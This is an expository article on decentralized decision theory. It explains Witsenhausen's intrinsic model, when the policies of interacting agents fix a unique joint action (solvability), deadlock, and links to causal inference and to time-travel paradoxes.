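# When interacting decision makers determine one joint action: unique solutions, causal orderings and deadlock

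## Decisions that depend on one another

When several decision makers act on information that includes one another's actions, their decision rules form a system of simultaneous equations. Such a system may have one solution, several or none, so the rules may not determine what everyone does. Even when there is exactly one solution, the decision makers may be unable to carry it out because each is waiting for another to act. Three fields have studied the problem. Team theory, which began in economics, studies people who share a goal but know different things. Control theory studies machines and networks that several controllers steer at once, and game theory studies decision makers whose goals may conflict.

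The problem arises in practice wherever nobody can fix the order of the decisions beforehand. Teneketzis, in *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control*, lists packet-switched data networks, distributed databases, flexible manufacturing systems and networks of detectors. In a database, for instance, which of two transactions has to wait for the other may depend on the circumstances. An engineer could remove the difficulty by imposing one order on everybody, but Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, show by example that in some control problems every policy with a fixed order falls short of the best achievable result.

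### Agents, states and policies

In this theory, an agent makes only one decision, so a person who decides on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as two agents. *Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2024) explains why. On Tuesday the person may remember what they did on Monday. If both decisions belonged to one agent, that agent's information would depend on its own action, which is paradoxical because the agent would have to know what it will do before it could decide what to do. Treating the person as two agents lets the theory require that no agent's information depend on its own action, while leaving open how much Tuesday's agent remembers. Agents need not be people, and in control theory they are usually computers or devices.

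The state of nature, usually written ω (omega), is a single variable containing everything uncertain that no agent chooses, such as the weather, sensor noise, a coin toss or somebody's private tastes. We can treat ω as settled before anybody acts, even if it includes a coin toss that happens later. Teneketzis points out that nothing is lost by imagining that the toss has already happened and that agents learn the result only when they need it.

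Agent 1 chooses an action u₁, agent 2 an action u₂, and so on. The joint action u = (u₁, u₂, …) is the list of all these actions. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent knows into its action. "Take the umbrella" is an action, and "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain" is a policy. Agent 1's policy is γ₁ (gamma), and a policy profile γ = (γ₁, γ₂, …) contains one policy for each agent. Control engineers call a profile a "design", and game theorists usually call policies "strategies". What an agent knows may include all or part of the state and some of the other agents' actions. An information field describes this knowledge exactly, as the set of events that the agent can tell apart when it acts.

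Finally, each agent has a payoff, a number attached to each combination of state and joint action, and prefers policies that make its payoff higher on average. Agents that have the same payoff but possibly different information form a team. Roy Radner, an economist and one of the founders of team theory, describes it as a middle ground between individual decision under uncertainty and the theory of games (Radner 2018). A team has one goal, as a single decision maker does, but no agent controls or knows everything, as in a game. In a game the payoffs may differ, and one player may be responsible for several agents.

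### Copying and doing the opposite

The smallest case in which policies can fail to determine one joint action has two agents and no uncertainty. Each agent chooses 0 or 1 and sees the other's choice. Each therefore has four possible policies: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the other's choice, or do the opposite.

If both copy each other, then u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁. Two joint actions satisfy these equations, (0,0) and (1,1), and the policies do not single out either one.

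Now suppose that agent 1 copies agent 2 and agent 2 does the opposite of agent 1, so that u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = 1 − u₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = 1 − u₁, so u₁ = ½, which is not an available action. Checking the four possible joint actions also shows that none of them works. At (0,0) agent 2 should have chosen 1, at (0,1) agent 1 should have chosen 1, at (1,1) agent 2 should have chosen 0, and at (1,0) agent 1 should have chosen 0, which leads back to (0,0).

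Each agent has four policies, so there are sixteen profiles, few enough to solve them all. Each cell lists the joint actions consistent with that profile, with agent 1's action first.

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | always 0 | always 1 | copy | opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always 0** | (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| **always 1** | (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| **copy** | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) and (1,1) | none |
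| **opposite** | (1,0) | (0,1) | none | (0,1) and (1,0) |

Twelve profiles have one solution, two have two solutions and two have none. In the four profiles without a unique solution, both agents' choices depend on what they see. Copying gives a unique solution when the other agent always chooses 1, so the failures come from the combination of policies rather than from any single policy. These combinations are possible because the arrangement lets each agent respond to the other.

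For any number of agents, and with the state of nature back in, the condition on the joint action is

u = γ(ω, u).

This is the closed-loop equation, shorthand for one equation per agent, uᵢ = γᵢ(ω, u). Each agent's action equals what its policy prescribes, given the state and all the actions. The name comes from control engineering, where a loop is closed when a system's output feeds back into its input, just as u appears on both sides here. A solution is a fixed point of γ(ω, ·).

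The number of solutions can change with the state. Suppose agent 1 copies agent 2's action, while agent 2 copies agent 1's action when ω = 0 and does the opposite when ω = 1. This policy profile has two solutions when ω = 0 and none when ω = 1, so a claim that policies determine what happens has to hold in each state.

The joint action is easy to determine if one agent can act first. Suppose agent 1 sees only ω, and agent 2 sees ω and agent 1's action. Then u₁ = γ₁(ω), and substitution gives u₂ = γ₂(ω, γ₁(ω)). There is exactly one solution for each ω, whatever the two policies are.

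The copying example is impossible in practice because two people cannot each wait to see the other's choice before choosing. This is easy to notice in such a small example but much harder to see in a larger system. Agent 1 may need agent 2's action only in some states, agent 2 may need agent 3's only after certain choices, and whether these dependencies ever form a cycle may depend on the policies. The closed-loop equation does not represent time. It specifies which actions are consistent with a set of policies, but not how those actions could come about.

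### Three separate questions

Three questions about such a system are easy to run together:

1. Do the given policies fix one joint action in every state?
2. Can the agents act it out in some order, so that nobody needs to know an action that comes later?
3. Given what the agents want, is there one profile of best policies?

The table above shows the joint actions for a single arrangement, and these matter once payoffs depend on them. Suppose the two agents are a team that earns 2 if both choose 1, earns 1 if both choose 0, and earns nothing if they differ. The profile "both copy" then has no definite value, because it is worth 2 at one solution and 1 at the other. Teneketzis gives a two-agent example with the same defect in each of its two states, and concludes that the expected reward does not exist and that the optimisation problem is not well-posed. The profile "copy and opposite" has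 no outcome at all, so it cannot be assigned a payoff.

If the agents can act one after another, each knowing only the state and the earlier actions, substitution always produces a unique solution. However, a unique solution does not guarantee that such an order exists. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) presents an arrangement of three agents, due to the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen, in which every policy profile has exactly one solution but no agent can go first. This situation, in which no remaining agent can act because each needs another's action first, is called a deadlock. Avoiding deadlock does not require the same order in every state. *Two Players Game Theory with Information* (De Lara and Heymann, 2016) describes two players who each move first in a different state of nature, so that each sometimes depends on the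 other, but never both in the same state.

The question about best policies needs two more definitions. A best response is the action or policy that is best for an agent, given those of the others. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile in which everyone plays a best response to the rest. Write Jᵢ(γ) for agent i's average payoff when the agents use the profile γ, with the average running over the states of nature. Then γ* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every policy β open to that agent,

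Jᵢ(γ*) ≥ Jᵢ(β, γ*₋ᵢ),

where γ*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all agents except i. In a team the same condition has a second name, person-by-person optimality: no single agent can improve the common result by changing only its own policy. That is weaker than being the best profile of all. Take the team with payoffs 2, 1 and 0 again, but now let neither agent see anything, so that a policy is merely a choice of 0 or 1. Every profile trivially has one outcome, and the agents can move in any order. Still, there are two equilibria. If the other agent chooses 1, the best response is 1, and if the other chooses 0, the best response is 0. Both (1,1) and (0,0) pass the test, although (0,0) earns the team only half as much.

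The equations are the same as before, but their meaning has changed. Each agent's best response is to copy the other, so the equilibria solve u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁. If the payoffs change so that agent 2 wants to differ from agent 1, the best responses become "copy" and "opposite", which have no common solution unless the agents may randomise. Heymann and colleagues trace the interaction between decision makers to two sources, information and payoffs, which correspond to the first and second uses of the equations. In the first use, the agents see each other and follow fixed rules, whatever they want. If no solution exists, the description fits no possible course of events. In the second use, the agents see nothing, and a solution is a pair of choices that neither agent would wish to change. If no solution exists, the agents can still choose, but one of them would have done better with the other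 action.

The questions are connected in one respect. The definition of a Nash equilibrium compares the payoff of γ* with the payoff after each possible change by one agent, so all those altered profiles need outcomes too. Suppose again that the team's two agents see each other, with agent 1 always choosing 1 and agent 2 copying. The outcome is (1,1) and the payoff is 2, the highest possible. Testing whether this is an equilibrium means checking each agent's alternatives. If agent 1 switches to "always 0", the payoff falls to 1. If it switches to "copy", the payoff is 1 or 2, and if it switches to "opposite", there is no payoff to compare. De Lara and Heymann avoid this problem by working with arrangements in which every pair of policies gives exactly one outcome in each state. Each pair then has a definite payoff in each state, and they define equilibrium by comparing the averages of these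 payoffs.

### Where the questions come from

Researchers asked which policies are best for a team before they asked whether a team's policies define an outcome. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak, 1955) drew on the economic theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication, and began with the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". Marschak and Radner asked which decision rules are best for a team whose members know different things. Their discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), appeared in a statistics journal in 1962. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2017) summarises Radner's results, which connect person-by-person optimality with optimality for the whole team. They concern static teams, in which no agent's information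 depends on another's action. In a static team the closed-loop equation reduces to u = γ(ω), so the policies always define an outcome. Game theorists had not faced the question either, because since Harold Kuhn's work of 1953 they had drawn games as trees, and following the branches that the policies select leads to exactly one end point. In 1971 Witsenhausen dropped the tree. He described only what each agent can know, without fixing an order of play in advance, so he had to ask when a set of policies defines an outcome. Heymann and colleagues, who carried his model over into game theory, note that Kuhn starts with the chronology and then adds the information, while Witsenhausen starts with the information, from which a chronology may or may not follow.

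## How the intrinsic model describes who knows what

Witsenhausen set out what control theorists now call the intrinsic model in *On Information Structures, Feedback and Causality* (1971). The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a specification of which combinations of state and actions each agent can tell apart. It has no clock, list of moves or diagram of who reports to whom.

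### Configurations and cells

Take the set Ω of all states of nature and the sets U₁, …, U_N of actions open to the N agents. Then form every combination of one state with one action for each agent:

H = Ω × U₁ × … × U_N.

Witsenhausen called H the hybrid space. Heymann and colleagues call it the configuration space and call each element (ω, u₁, …, u_N) a configuration. A configuration is one complete way for things to turn out, and H contains all of them, including many that sensible policies would never produce. In the copying example, with two agents, two actions each and no uncertainty, the configurations are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

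In a finite system, a partition of H describes an agent's information field. It divides H into cells so that each configuration lies in exactly one cell, and the agent cannot distinguish configurations in the same cell. If agent 1 sees agent 2's action, its cells are {(0,0), (1,0)}, where agent 2 chose 0, and {(0,1), (1,1)}, where agent 2 chose 1. An agent that sees nothing has one cell, H itself. The field is the collection of all unions of cells, which are the events that the agent can tell have or have not occurred.

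A policy for agent k is then a function γₖ from H to Uₖ that is constant on each cell. Such a function is called measurable with respect to the field. This means an agent cannot respond differently to situations that look the same to it. An agent with m cells and n actions has nᵐ policies. Each agent in the copying example therefore has 2² = 4 policies, and an agent with two actions that sees nothing has only two ("always 0" and "always 1").

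An agent's information may not depend on its own action, so its cells never separate two configurations that differ only in that action. Heymann and colleagues prove that without this restriction, some policies would not determine a unique joint action. For example, suppose agent 1 could tell (0,0) from (1,0). Let agent 2 always choose 0, and let agent 1 choose 0 in the cell containing (0,0) and 1 everywhere else. Then (0,0) and (1,0) both satisfy the two policies, because when agent 2 chooses 0, agent 1's policy prescribes whichever action agent 1 takes.

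When states or actions form a continuum, partitions are no longer enough, and the field becomes a σ-field, a collection of sets that also contains the complement of each member and the union of any sequence of members. Heymann and colleagues show why with a bargaining game. Agent 1 offers a share between 0 and 1, and agent 2 sees the offer and accepts or refuses, so a policy for agent 2 is a set of acceptable offers. Some sets of numbers are so irregular that probability theory cannot assign them a probability. If agent 2's acceptable offers form such a set and agent 1 draws its offer at random, the average payoff is undefined. Restricting agent 2's field to well-behaved sets rules out these policies. The restriction is unnecessary if the players care about the worst case instead of the average.

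### Doing without observations and state equations

Engineers usually describe information through signals. Agent k receives an observation yₖ = hₖ(ω, u) and applies a rule gₖ to it, so that uₖ = gₖ(yₖ). Substitution gives

uₖ = gₖ(hₖ(ω, u)) = γₖ(ω, u),

and the observation has dropped out. Teneketzis counts this among Witsenhausen's crucial insights: an observation affects a decision only through the field that it induces, in which configurations giving the same signal share a cell. A Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer produce different numbers but the same cells, so an agent has exactly the same policies with either.

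Control problems also usually track a condition that changes over time, such as the position of a ship, through a state equation xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where wₜ is a disturbance. The condition x is different from the state of nature ω, which never changes. A book chapter, *Dual Effect for Multi-Agent Stochastic Input-Output Systems*, translates such problems into the intrinsic model by making each period an agent and letting ω consist of the initial condition and all the disturbances. Every later condition is then a function of ω and the actions, so the model doesn't need to list it separately.

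A two-period problem with a lamp is small enough to write out. The lamp starts on (x₁ = 1) or off (x₁ = 0). Agent 1 sees it and either flips the switch (u₁ = 1) or leaves it alone (u₁ = 0). A passer-by may then flip it too (w = 1). Agent 2 sees the lamp and makes the same choice as agent 1 did. With addition in which 1 + 1 = 0, the state equations are

x₂ = x₁ + u₁ + w and x₃ = x₂ + u₂.

Suppose the lamp should be off at the end and each flip by an agent slightly lowers the payoff. The payoff depends on x₃, u₁ and u₂. Since x₃ = x₁ + u₁ + w + u₂, the payoff is a function of the configuration. The state of nature ω = (x₁, w) has four values, so H has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. Agent 1 has two cells of eight configurations each, one for each value of x₁. Agent 2's cells depend on what it remembers.

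| What agent 2 knows | Cells | Configurations in each cell | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the lamp is on now | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| also whether it was on at the start | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| also whether agent 1 flipped the switch | 8 | 2 | 256 |

If one person makes both decisions, the last row describes perfect recall, meaning the later agent knows everything the earlier one knew and what it did.

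In the middle row, agent 2 could work out u₁ if it knew agent 1's policy, because it knows what agent 1 saw. The partition leaves out this inference because it has to be the same for all policies. What an agent learns about the state can therefore change with the policies while its field stays fixed. In an example from the same chapter, agent 1 observes a number ω and chooses a number u₁, and agent 2 sees only the difference u₁ − ω. Agent 2 can compute ω exactly if agent 1 always chooses 0, but learns nothing about ω if agent 1 chooses u₁ = ω, because the difference is then always zero. Control theorists call this influence of present actions on later information the dual effect.

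### Why the model has no clock

The agents in the lamp problem are numbered in the order in which they act, but in the model the numbers are only names. The order comes from the fields, because agent 2's cells depend on u₁ but agent 1's cells do not depend on u₂. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, make the same point about a leader and a follower. The model does not state that the leader moves first, but the follower may know the leader's action and the leader cannot know the follower's, so only one order is possible.

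Witsenhausen had a practical reason for leaving time out of the intrinsic model. In a passage that Teneketzis quotes, he warns that when many devices each hold part of the information, a device may be unable to tell from its data which decisions have already been made. Starting from a timetable of decisions means assuming that this problem is already solved.

Time can still matter in the intrinsic model, although the model has no built-in clock. If an agent can read a clock, the reading is one more observation and splits the agent's cells further. If someone can choose when to act, the modeller can include one agent for each possible moment and give each the option of doing nothing.

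A timetable is most obviously artificial in a simultaneous game. Drawing the game as a tree requires putting one player's move first and hiding it from the other, though either player could have gone first. In the intrinsic model, two agents with two actions each and no uncertainty have four configurations, and each agent has one information cell containing all four. "Simultaneous" means only that neither agent's information depends on the other's action, so one could act on Monday and the other on Friday.

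The same notation covers private information. Mahajan and Yüksel's *Team Decision Theory* gives an example with three states, in which agent 1 chooses up or down and agent 2 chooses left or right. Agent 1 can tell ω₁ from the other two states but cannot tell ω₂ from ω₃. Agent 2 can recognise ω₃ but cannot tell ω₁ from ω₂. The team wants to minimise its average loss.

| State (probability) | up, left | up, right | down, left | down, right |
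|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| ω₂ (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ω₃ (0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent has two cells and therefore four policies, so there are sixteen profiles. In the best profile, agent 1 chooses up in ω₁ and down otherwise, and agent 2 chooses left in ω₃ and right otherwise. The losses in ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.3. Each loss is the smallest in its row, so the team does as well as it could if both agents knew the state. In ω₂ neither agent knows the state, but they could identify it by pooling their information.

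### Three agents whose order depends on the state

A tree could represent everything so far, with an arbitrary first mover where necessary. The next example has no single order that works in every state. Agents 1, 2 and 3 choose u₁, u₂ and u₃, each 0 or 1, and the state ω is also 0 or 1. Agent 1 sees ω·u₂, agent 2 sees (1 − ω)·u₁, and agent 3 sees ω. There are sixteen configurations. The table shows what each signal amounts to once the state is given.

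| Signal | In state 0 | In state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1's, ω·u₂ | always 0 | equal to u₂ |
| agent 2's, (1 − ω)·u₁ | equal to u₁ | always 0 |
| agent 3's, ω | always 0 | always 1 |

Each agent has two cells, one for each value of its signal. Agent 1 sees the signal 1 only when ω = 1 and u₂ = 1. When it sees 0, it cannot tell whether the state is 0, or the state is 1 and agent 2 chose 0.

In state 0, agent 1's signal is 0 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 1 can act before agent 2. Agent 2's signal equals u₁ in this state, so agent 2 has to wait for agent 1. In state 1, agent 2's signal is 0 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 2 can act before agent 1, and agent 1 has to wait for u₂. Agent 3 needs only the state and can act at any point. No fixed order works in both states, because whichever of agents 1 and 2 goes first needs the other's action in one of them.

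Each of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policy profiles still gives exactly one joint action in each state. Agent i's policy γᵢ is a function of its signal. In state 0, u₁ = γ₁(0) and then u₂ = γ₂(u₁). In state 1, u₂ = γ₂(0) and then u₁ = γ₁(u₂). In both states, u₃ = γ₃(ω). If agent 1 does the opposite of its signal while agents 2 and 3 copy theirs, the joint action (u₁, u₂, u₃) is (1, 1, 0) in state 0 and (1, 0, 1) in state 1. The same policies for agents 1 and 2 had no solution when the two could see each other's actions in full.

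To run this system, some mechanism has to deliver each signal as soon as it is determined. Agent 1 might then notice that its signal arrived early and infer that the state was 0. If the modeller allows for this, agent 1 needs three cells instead of two: ω = 0, ω = 1 with u₂ = 0, and ω = 1 with u₂ = 1. The order in each state stays the same, but agent 1 now has eight policies instead of four.

### Randomising, staying idle and other assumptions

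Witsenhausen assumed a finite number of agents, so a control problem has to stop after finitely many periods. Heymann and colleagues see no formal difficulty in dropping this assumption, and suggest that the model could then cover games in continuous time and games among a continuum of players. Teneketzis also lists the condition that each agent has at least two actions. This is a minor restriction, since an agent with only one action has nothing to decide.

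Because ω can include coin tosses, agents can randomise even though a policy is a fixed rule. The information fields specify which agents see each coin. Giving agent 1 a private coin doubles the number of states and splits each of agent 1's cells in two, while the other agents' cells don't depend on the coin. If two agents see the same coin, they can coordinate without seeing each other's actions. For example, if both choose 1 on heads and 0 on tails, their actions always match, although nobody could have predicted them.

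An agent that may not need to act has an action with no effect. Heymann and colleagues give the example of a man who phones one of two former lovers, Q and R, to propose marriage, and phones the other only if the first refuses. The caller counts as two agents, one for each possible call, and the second agent's actions include "stop". Each woman knows whether he has called her but not whether he called her first. The order in which the agents act depends on an earlier action, his choice of whom to call first, rather than on the state. If he calls Q first, the order is first call, Q's answer, second call, R's answer. If he calls R first, Q and R change places.

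### Later uses

Witsenhausen's model contains no goals, so Heymann and colleagues added players with preferences to obtain what they call games in product form. Their main result extends a theorem of Kuhn's to these games. If a player has perfect recall, drawing a complete plan at random before the game starts is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision. They prove this and a converse for games in which the actions may form a continuum.

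*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) applies the framework to electricity pricing. In one example, a producer sets peak and off-peak prices at the start of the year, and a consumer then chooses how much to use each day. That makes two players but 366 agents, one for the producer and 365 for the consumer. The paper also rewrites several published pricing models in this form, because the usual formulations often overlook what each party knows when it decides. In machine learning research, *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) counts agents the same way, treating n learners acting over H time steps as n × H agents.

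In causal inference, the "agents" need not decide anything. A structural causal model, the standard tool associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines each variable as a function of certain other variables and its own random term. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, treat each variable as an agent and its function as a policy. The variable's information field specifies what it may depend on. Pearl's approach usually represents these dependencies with arrows, which cannot show that one variable depends on another only in some circumstances. A diagram of the three-agent example would need arrows in both directions between agents 1 and 2, which looks like a cycle even though neither state contains one. Information fields can specify which dependence holds in each state. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules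 for predicting the effect of an intervention from observational data, reduces in this framework to a single condition that also applies to systems with cycles. For one such system, Heymann and colleagues derive an independence between variables that an earlier method for cyclic systems does not detect.

Mahadevan (2021), in *Universal Decision Models*, uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the mappings between them, to bring causal models, games and reinforcement learning into one framework built on information fields. Like Witsenhausen, he assumes no order among the agents in advance. His motivating cases are a honeybee swarm choosing a new home and a cloud computing network. One operation he studies is pooling information. Suppose the state is a number from 1 to 9. One computer can distinguish the blocks {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and another the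 blocks {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Together they can distinguish {1,2,3}, {4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and {9}. Mahadevan concentrates on this kind of structure. He says little about algorithms and only sketches an application, to a market linking producers and consumers.

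## When every policy profile gives exactly one joint action

Witsenhausen called an information structure solvable, or said it had property S, if exactly one joint action u solves the closed-loop equation u = γ(ω, u) for every policy profile γ and every state ω. The example of three agents whose order depends on the state has this property. The copying pair lacks it because four of its sixteen policy profiles fail the condition, and one would have been enough. The definition doesn't involve payoffs or probabilities, so a state that almost never occurs counts as much as any other. Heymann and colleagues call the same property "playability", a word they thought game theorists would find more telling.

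In a solvable structure, each profile γ defines a function from states to joint actions, called its solution map. The notation u(ω; γ) denotes the joint action that γ produces in state ω.

### What an average payoff requires

With finitely many states, the average payoff of a profile is

J(γ) = Σ P(ω) · V(ω, u(ω; γ)),

where the sum runs over the states, P(ω) is the probability of a state and V is the payoff. The formula needs one joint action for each state. In the earlier team whose two agents copy each other, the solutions (1,1) and (0,0) are worth 2 and 1. If the state is a fair coin that neither agent sees, there are four ways to fill in the formula. They give averages of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and nothing in the policies favours any of them.

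An analyst could add a rule for choosing among several solutions, for example that the team always reaches its best one. The joint action would then depend on the rule as well as on the agents' policies. Two agents who merely copy each other would reliably coordinate on 1, although nothing in either policy favors 1. Such a rule cannot help a profile that has no solution.

With infinitely many states, the sum becomes an integral, and the solution map must be measurable in addition to there being one solution per state. A solution map is measurable if, for every event about the joint action, such as "agent 1 chooses a number above 5", the states that lead to it form a set that has a probability under P. A structure has property SM (solvability with measurability) if it has property S and every profile's solution map is measurable. If the payoff function is also bounded and measurable, every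 profile has an average payoff.

Although the policies are measurable by definition, Teneketzis reports that nobody knows whether their joint solution must be measurable too, that is, whether S implies SM in general. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Solvable systems are usually measurable*, prove the implication in two cases that cover most applications.

When the action sets are finite or countable, the joint action is a measurable function of the state. By property S, the solution is u in exactly those states ω where γ(ω, u) = u, and these states form an event because the policies are measurable. Any set of joint actions contains at most countably many values of u, so the states whose solution lies in that set form a countable union of events, which is also an event.

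That argument fails with a continuum of actions, because the union may run over uncountably many values. The other case covers Souslin spaces, which include the real line, its intervals and most other spaces that engineers use. In these spaces, a set of states is an event if both the set and its complement have the form "the states for which some u satisfies a given measurable condition". The set of states whose solution lies in C meets this test because the solution is unique. The solution lies in C exactly when some u in C solves the equation, and outside C exactly when some u outside C does.

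Some results need a slightly stronger condition than SM. For their version of Kuhn's theorem, Heymann and colleagues fix some agents' actions and require the outcome to be a jointly measurable function of the state and those actions. Every finite solvable structure meets this condition.

### Counting the solutions

Checking property S directly means solving the equations for every policy profile. In a finite structure there is a shortcut, because in any given state the number of solutions, averaged over all policy profiles, is exactly one.

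To prove this, fix the state ω and a joint action u. Suppose each agent k has nₖ actions. Then u is a solution exactly when every agent k's policy prescribes uₖ in the cell containing (ω, u). One in every nₖ of agent k's policies does so, since the choices in other cells are unrestricted. The agents' policies vary independently, so u is a solution for a fraction 1/(n₁·n₂·…·n_N) of all profiles. Summing this fraction over all n₁·n₂·…·n_N joint actions gives 1, which is the average number of solutions per profile.

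In the copying pair, each joint action should solve a quarter of the sixteen profiles. The joint action (0,0), for example, solves the four profiles in which each agent either always chooses 0 or copies. The other three joint actions also solve four profiles each, for a total of sixteen solutions. In the earlier table, twelve profiles have one solution, two have two and two have none, which gives the same total.

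In each state of a finite structure, the average number of solutions per profile is one, so **some profile has no solution if and only if some other profile has several**. A profile with three solutions, for example, must be offset by two profiles with none. If two agents see each other's actions and each has three actions instead of two, each agent has 27 policies, and there are 729 profiles.

| Number of solutions | Profiles | Total solutions |
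|---|---|---|
| none | 156 | 0 |
| one | 423 | 423 |
| two | 144 | 288 |
| three | 6 | 18 |
| **all profiles** | **729** | **729** |

The 144 profiles with two solutions each have one extra, and the six with three each have two extra. That makes 156 extra solutions, which is also the number of profiles with no solution.

The proof does not use the rule that an agent's information may not depend on its own action. If an agent could see its own choice of 0 or 1, it would still have the same four policies. "Always 0" and "always 1" would have one solution each, "copy" would have two and "opposite" would have none, so the average would again be one.

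The law makes property S easier to establish, because ruling out either kind of failure is enough. If no profile has more than one solution, or if every profile has at least one, then every profile has exactly one. The two kinds of failure occur in different profiles, though, as when "both copy" has too many solutions and "copy and opposite" has too few. Finding a profile that fails in one way does not directly show which profile fails in the other.

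### Paradoxes of time travel

Physicists reached the same equivalence while studying time travel. Some solutions of Einstein's equations of general relativity contain paths that lead back into their own past, so an event could be among its own causes. Baumeler and Wolf asked what such a world would have to be like if people in it could still act freely. In their 2015 paper, *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points*, each party receives something from its surroundings once, acts on it, and returns something. Deterministic surroundings are logically consistent only if there is exactly one fixed point whatever the parties do. In team theory's terms, the parties are agents, their local operations are policies, and the condition is property S.

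Baumeler and Tselentis (2020), in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, name the two failures after antinomies from the time-travel literature. In the grandfather antinomy, there is no solution. Their example is a robot that travels back in time and dismantles its younger self. The younger robot then never makes the trip, so nothing dismantles it, and it does make the trip. In the information antinomy, there are several solutions. Someone wakes up to find a book by the bed containing the proof of a famous conjecture, and later travels back to put it there. This involves no contradiction, but the book could have contained a different proof, and nothing determines which one it contains.

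People often regard the second story as the less serious problem because it contains no contradiction. Baumeler and Tselentis show that, if the parties are free to choose their policies and some choice leads to a contradiction, then another choice leads to several consistent histories, and vice versa. An earlier paper by Baumeler and other colleagues had shown that if every choice of policies has at least one solution, then every choice has exactly one. Baumeler and Tselentis add that the same conclusion follows if every choice has at most one solution.

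For finite sets, this follows from the counting law. The theorem also holds for infinite sets, where an average over all profiles has no obvious meaning. Suppose two agents each choose a real number and see the other's choice. If both copy, every pair of equal numbers is a solution. If agent 1 copies agent 2 and agent 2 adds one to what it sees, then u₁ = u₁ + 1, which has no solution. Baumeler and Tselentis prove the general case by removing agents one at a time. The same method also tests for property S.

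### Removing one agent at a time

Suppose that no agent's information depends on its own action and that agent k's policy is fixed. Agent k's action is then a function of the state and the other agents' actions. Substituting this function for uₖ in the other agents' information gives a smaller system without agent k. Deleting uₖ from any solution of the original system gives a solution of the smaller one. Conversely, a solution of the smaller system determines agent k's information and therefore its action, so it extends to exactly one solution of the original system. The two systems therefore have the same number of solutions.

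This gives a recursive test for solvability. If a structure has two or more agents and no agent's information depends on its own action, the structure is solvable if and only if it has an agent whose removal leaves a solvable structure for every policy that agent could have. When the structure is solvable, this holds for every agent. We repeat the test on the smaller structures until one agent is left. A structure with one agent is solvable exactly when that agent's information does not depend on its own action.

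If agent 1's policy was "always 0", removing it from the copying pair leaves agent 2 seeing a constant, which is harmless. If its policy was "copy", then u₁ = u₂, so agent 2, which sees u₁, now sees its own action and the structure fails.

Baumeler and Tselentis use the same removals in their proof. Suppose every profile has at least one solution, but one particular profile has two. Remove the agents one by one, giving each the policy it has in that profile. Each removal preserves the two solutions and the guarantee that every profile has at least one. The last agent left has a policy with two solutions, so what it sees must depend on what it does. Say it sees a when it chooses x, and something else, b, when it chooses y. Replace its policy with "y on seeing a, otherwise x". If it chooses x, it sees a and should have chosen y, and if it chooses y, it sees b and should have chosen x. This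 policy has no solution, which contradicts the guarantee. If instead every profile has at most one solution and some profile has none, the removals again end with an agent whose information depends on its own action. The policy "x on seeing a, otherwise y" then has two solutions, x and y, which is again a contradiction. The same pair of policies, with everyone else's actions held constant, shows that no agent's information could have depended on its own action before the removals, so the removals are legitimate.

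Testing a removed agent with only constant policies, which fix its action at each possible value in turn, saves work but misses some failures. Earlier papers on time travel proposed this shortcut, and *What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Three agents with two actions each form a ring in which agent 1 sees u₃, agent 2 sees u₁ and agent 3 sees u₂. If agent 1's action is fixed at 0, agent 2 sees 0 and agent 3 sees agent 2's action, so they can act in that order, and the same is true whichever agent is removed. But if all three copy what they see, both (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) are solutions. Fixing an action breaks the ring and hides this problem. Removing agent 1 with the policy "copy" keeps the ring closed and leaves agents 2 and 3 copying each other. Dourdent and colleagues repair the shortcut by testing every agent with the policies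 that leave some other agent able to notice what the removed agent had seen.

Suppose we remove every agent except k by fixing the others' policies. If the original structure is solvable, so is the remaining one-agent structure, and therefore agent k's information in each state does not depend on its own action. Heymann and colleagues prove the same result differently, showing that an agent in a solvable structure cannot change what it sees by changing only its own policy. The agent's choice in one cell therefore cannot affect how often another cell comes up, so it can look for a best response one cell at a time. For each cell, it picks the action with the highest average payoff over the states that lead there.

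### Comparing joint actions in pairs

Testing by removal still requires going through the policies of the removed agents. Dourdent and colleagues found a test for finite structures that involves no policies. A finite structure is solvable if and only if, in every state, **for any two different joint actions, some agent takes different actions in the two but sees the same thing in both**.

Suppose first that the structure passes the test, but some profile has two solutions, u and u′, in the same state. Then some agent k acts differently in u and u′ but sees the same thing in both. A policy prescribes one action for each thing the agent can see, so agent k's policy prescribes the same action in both solutions. That action would have to equal both uₖ and u′ₖ, which are different. So no profile has two solutions, and by the counting law every profile has exactly one. Dourdent and colleagues use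 the theorem of Baumeler and Tselentis for this last step.

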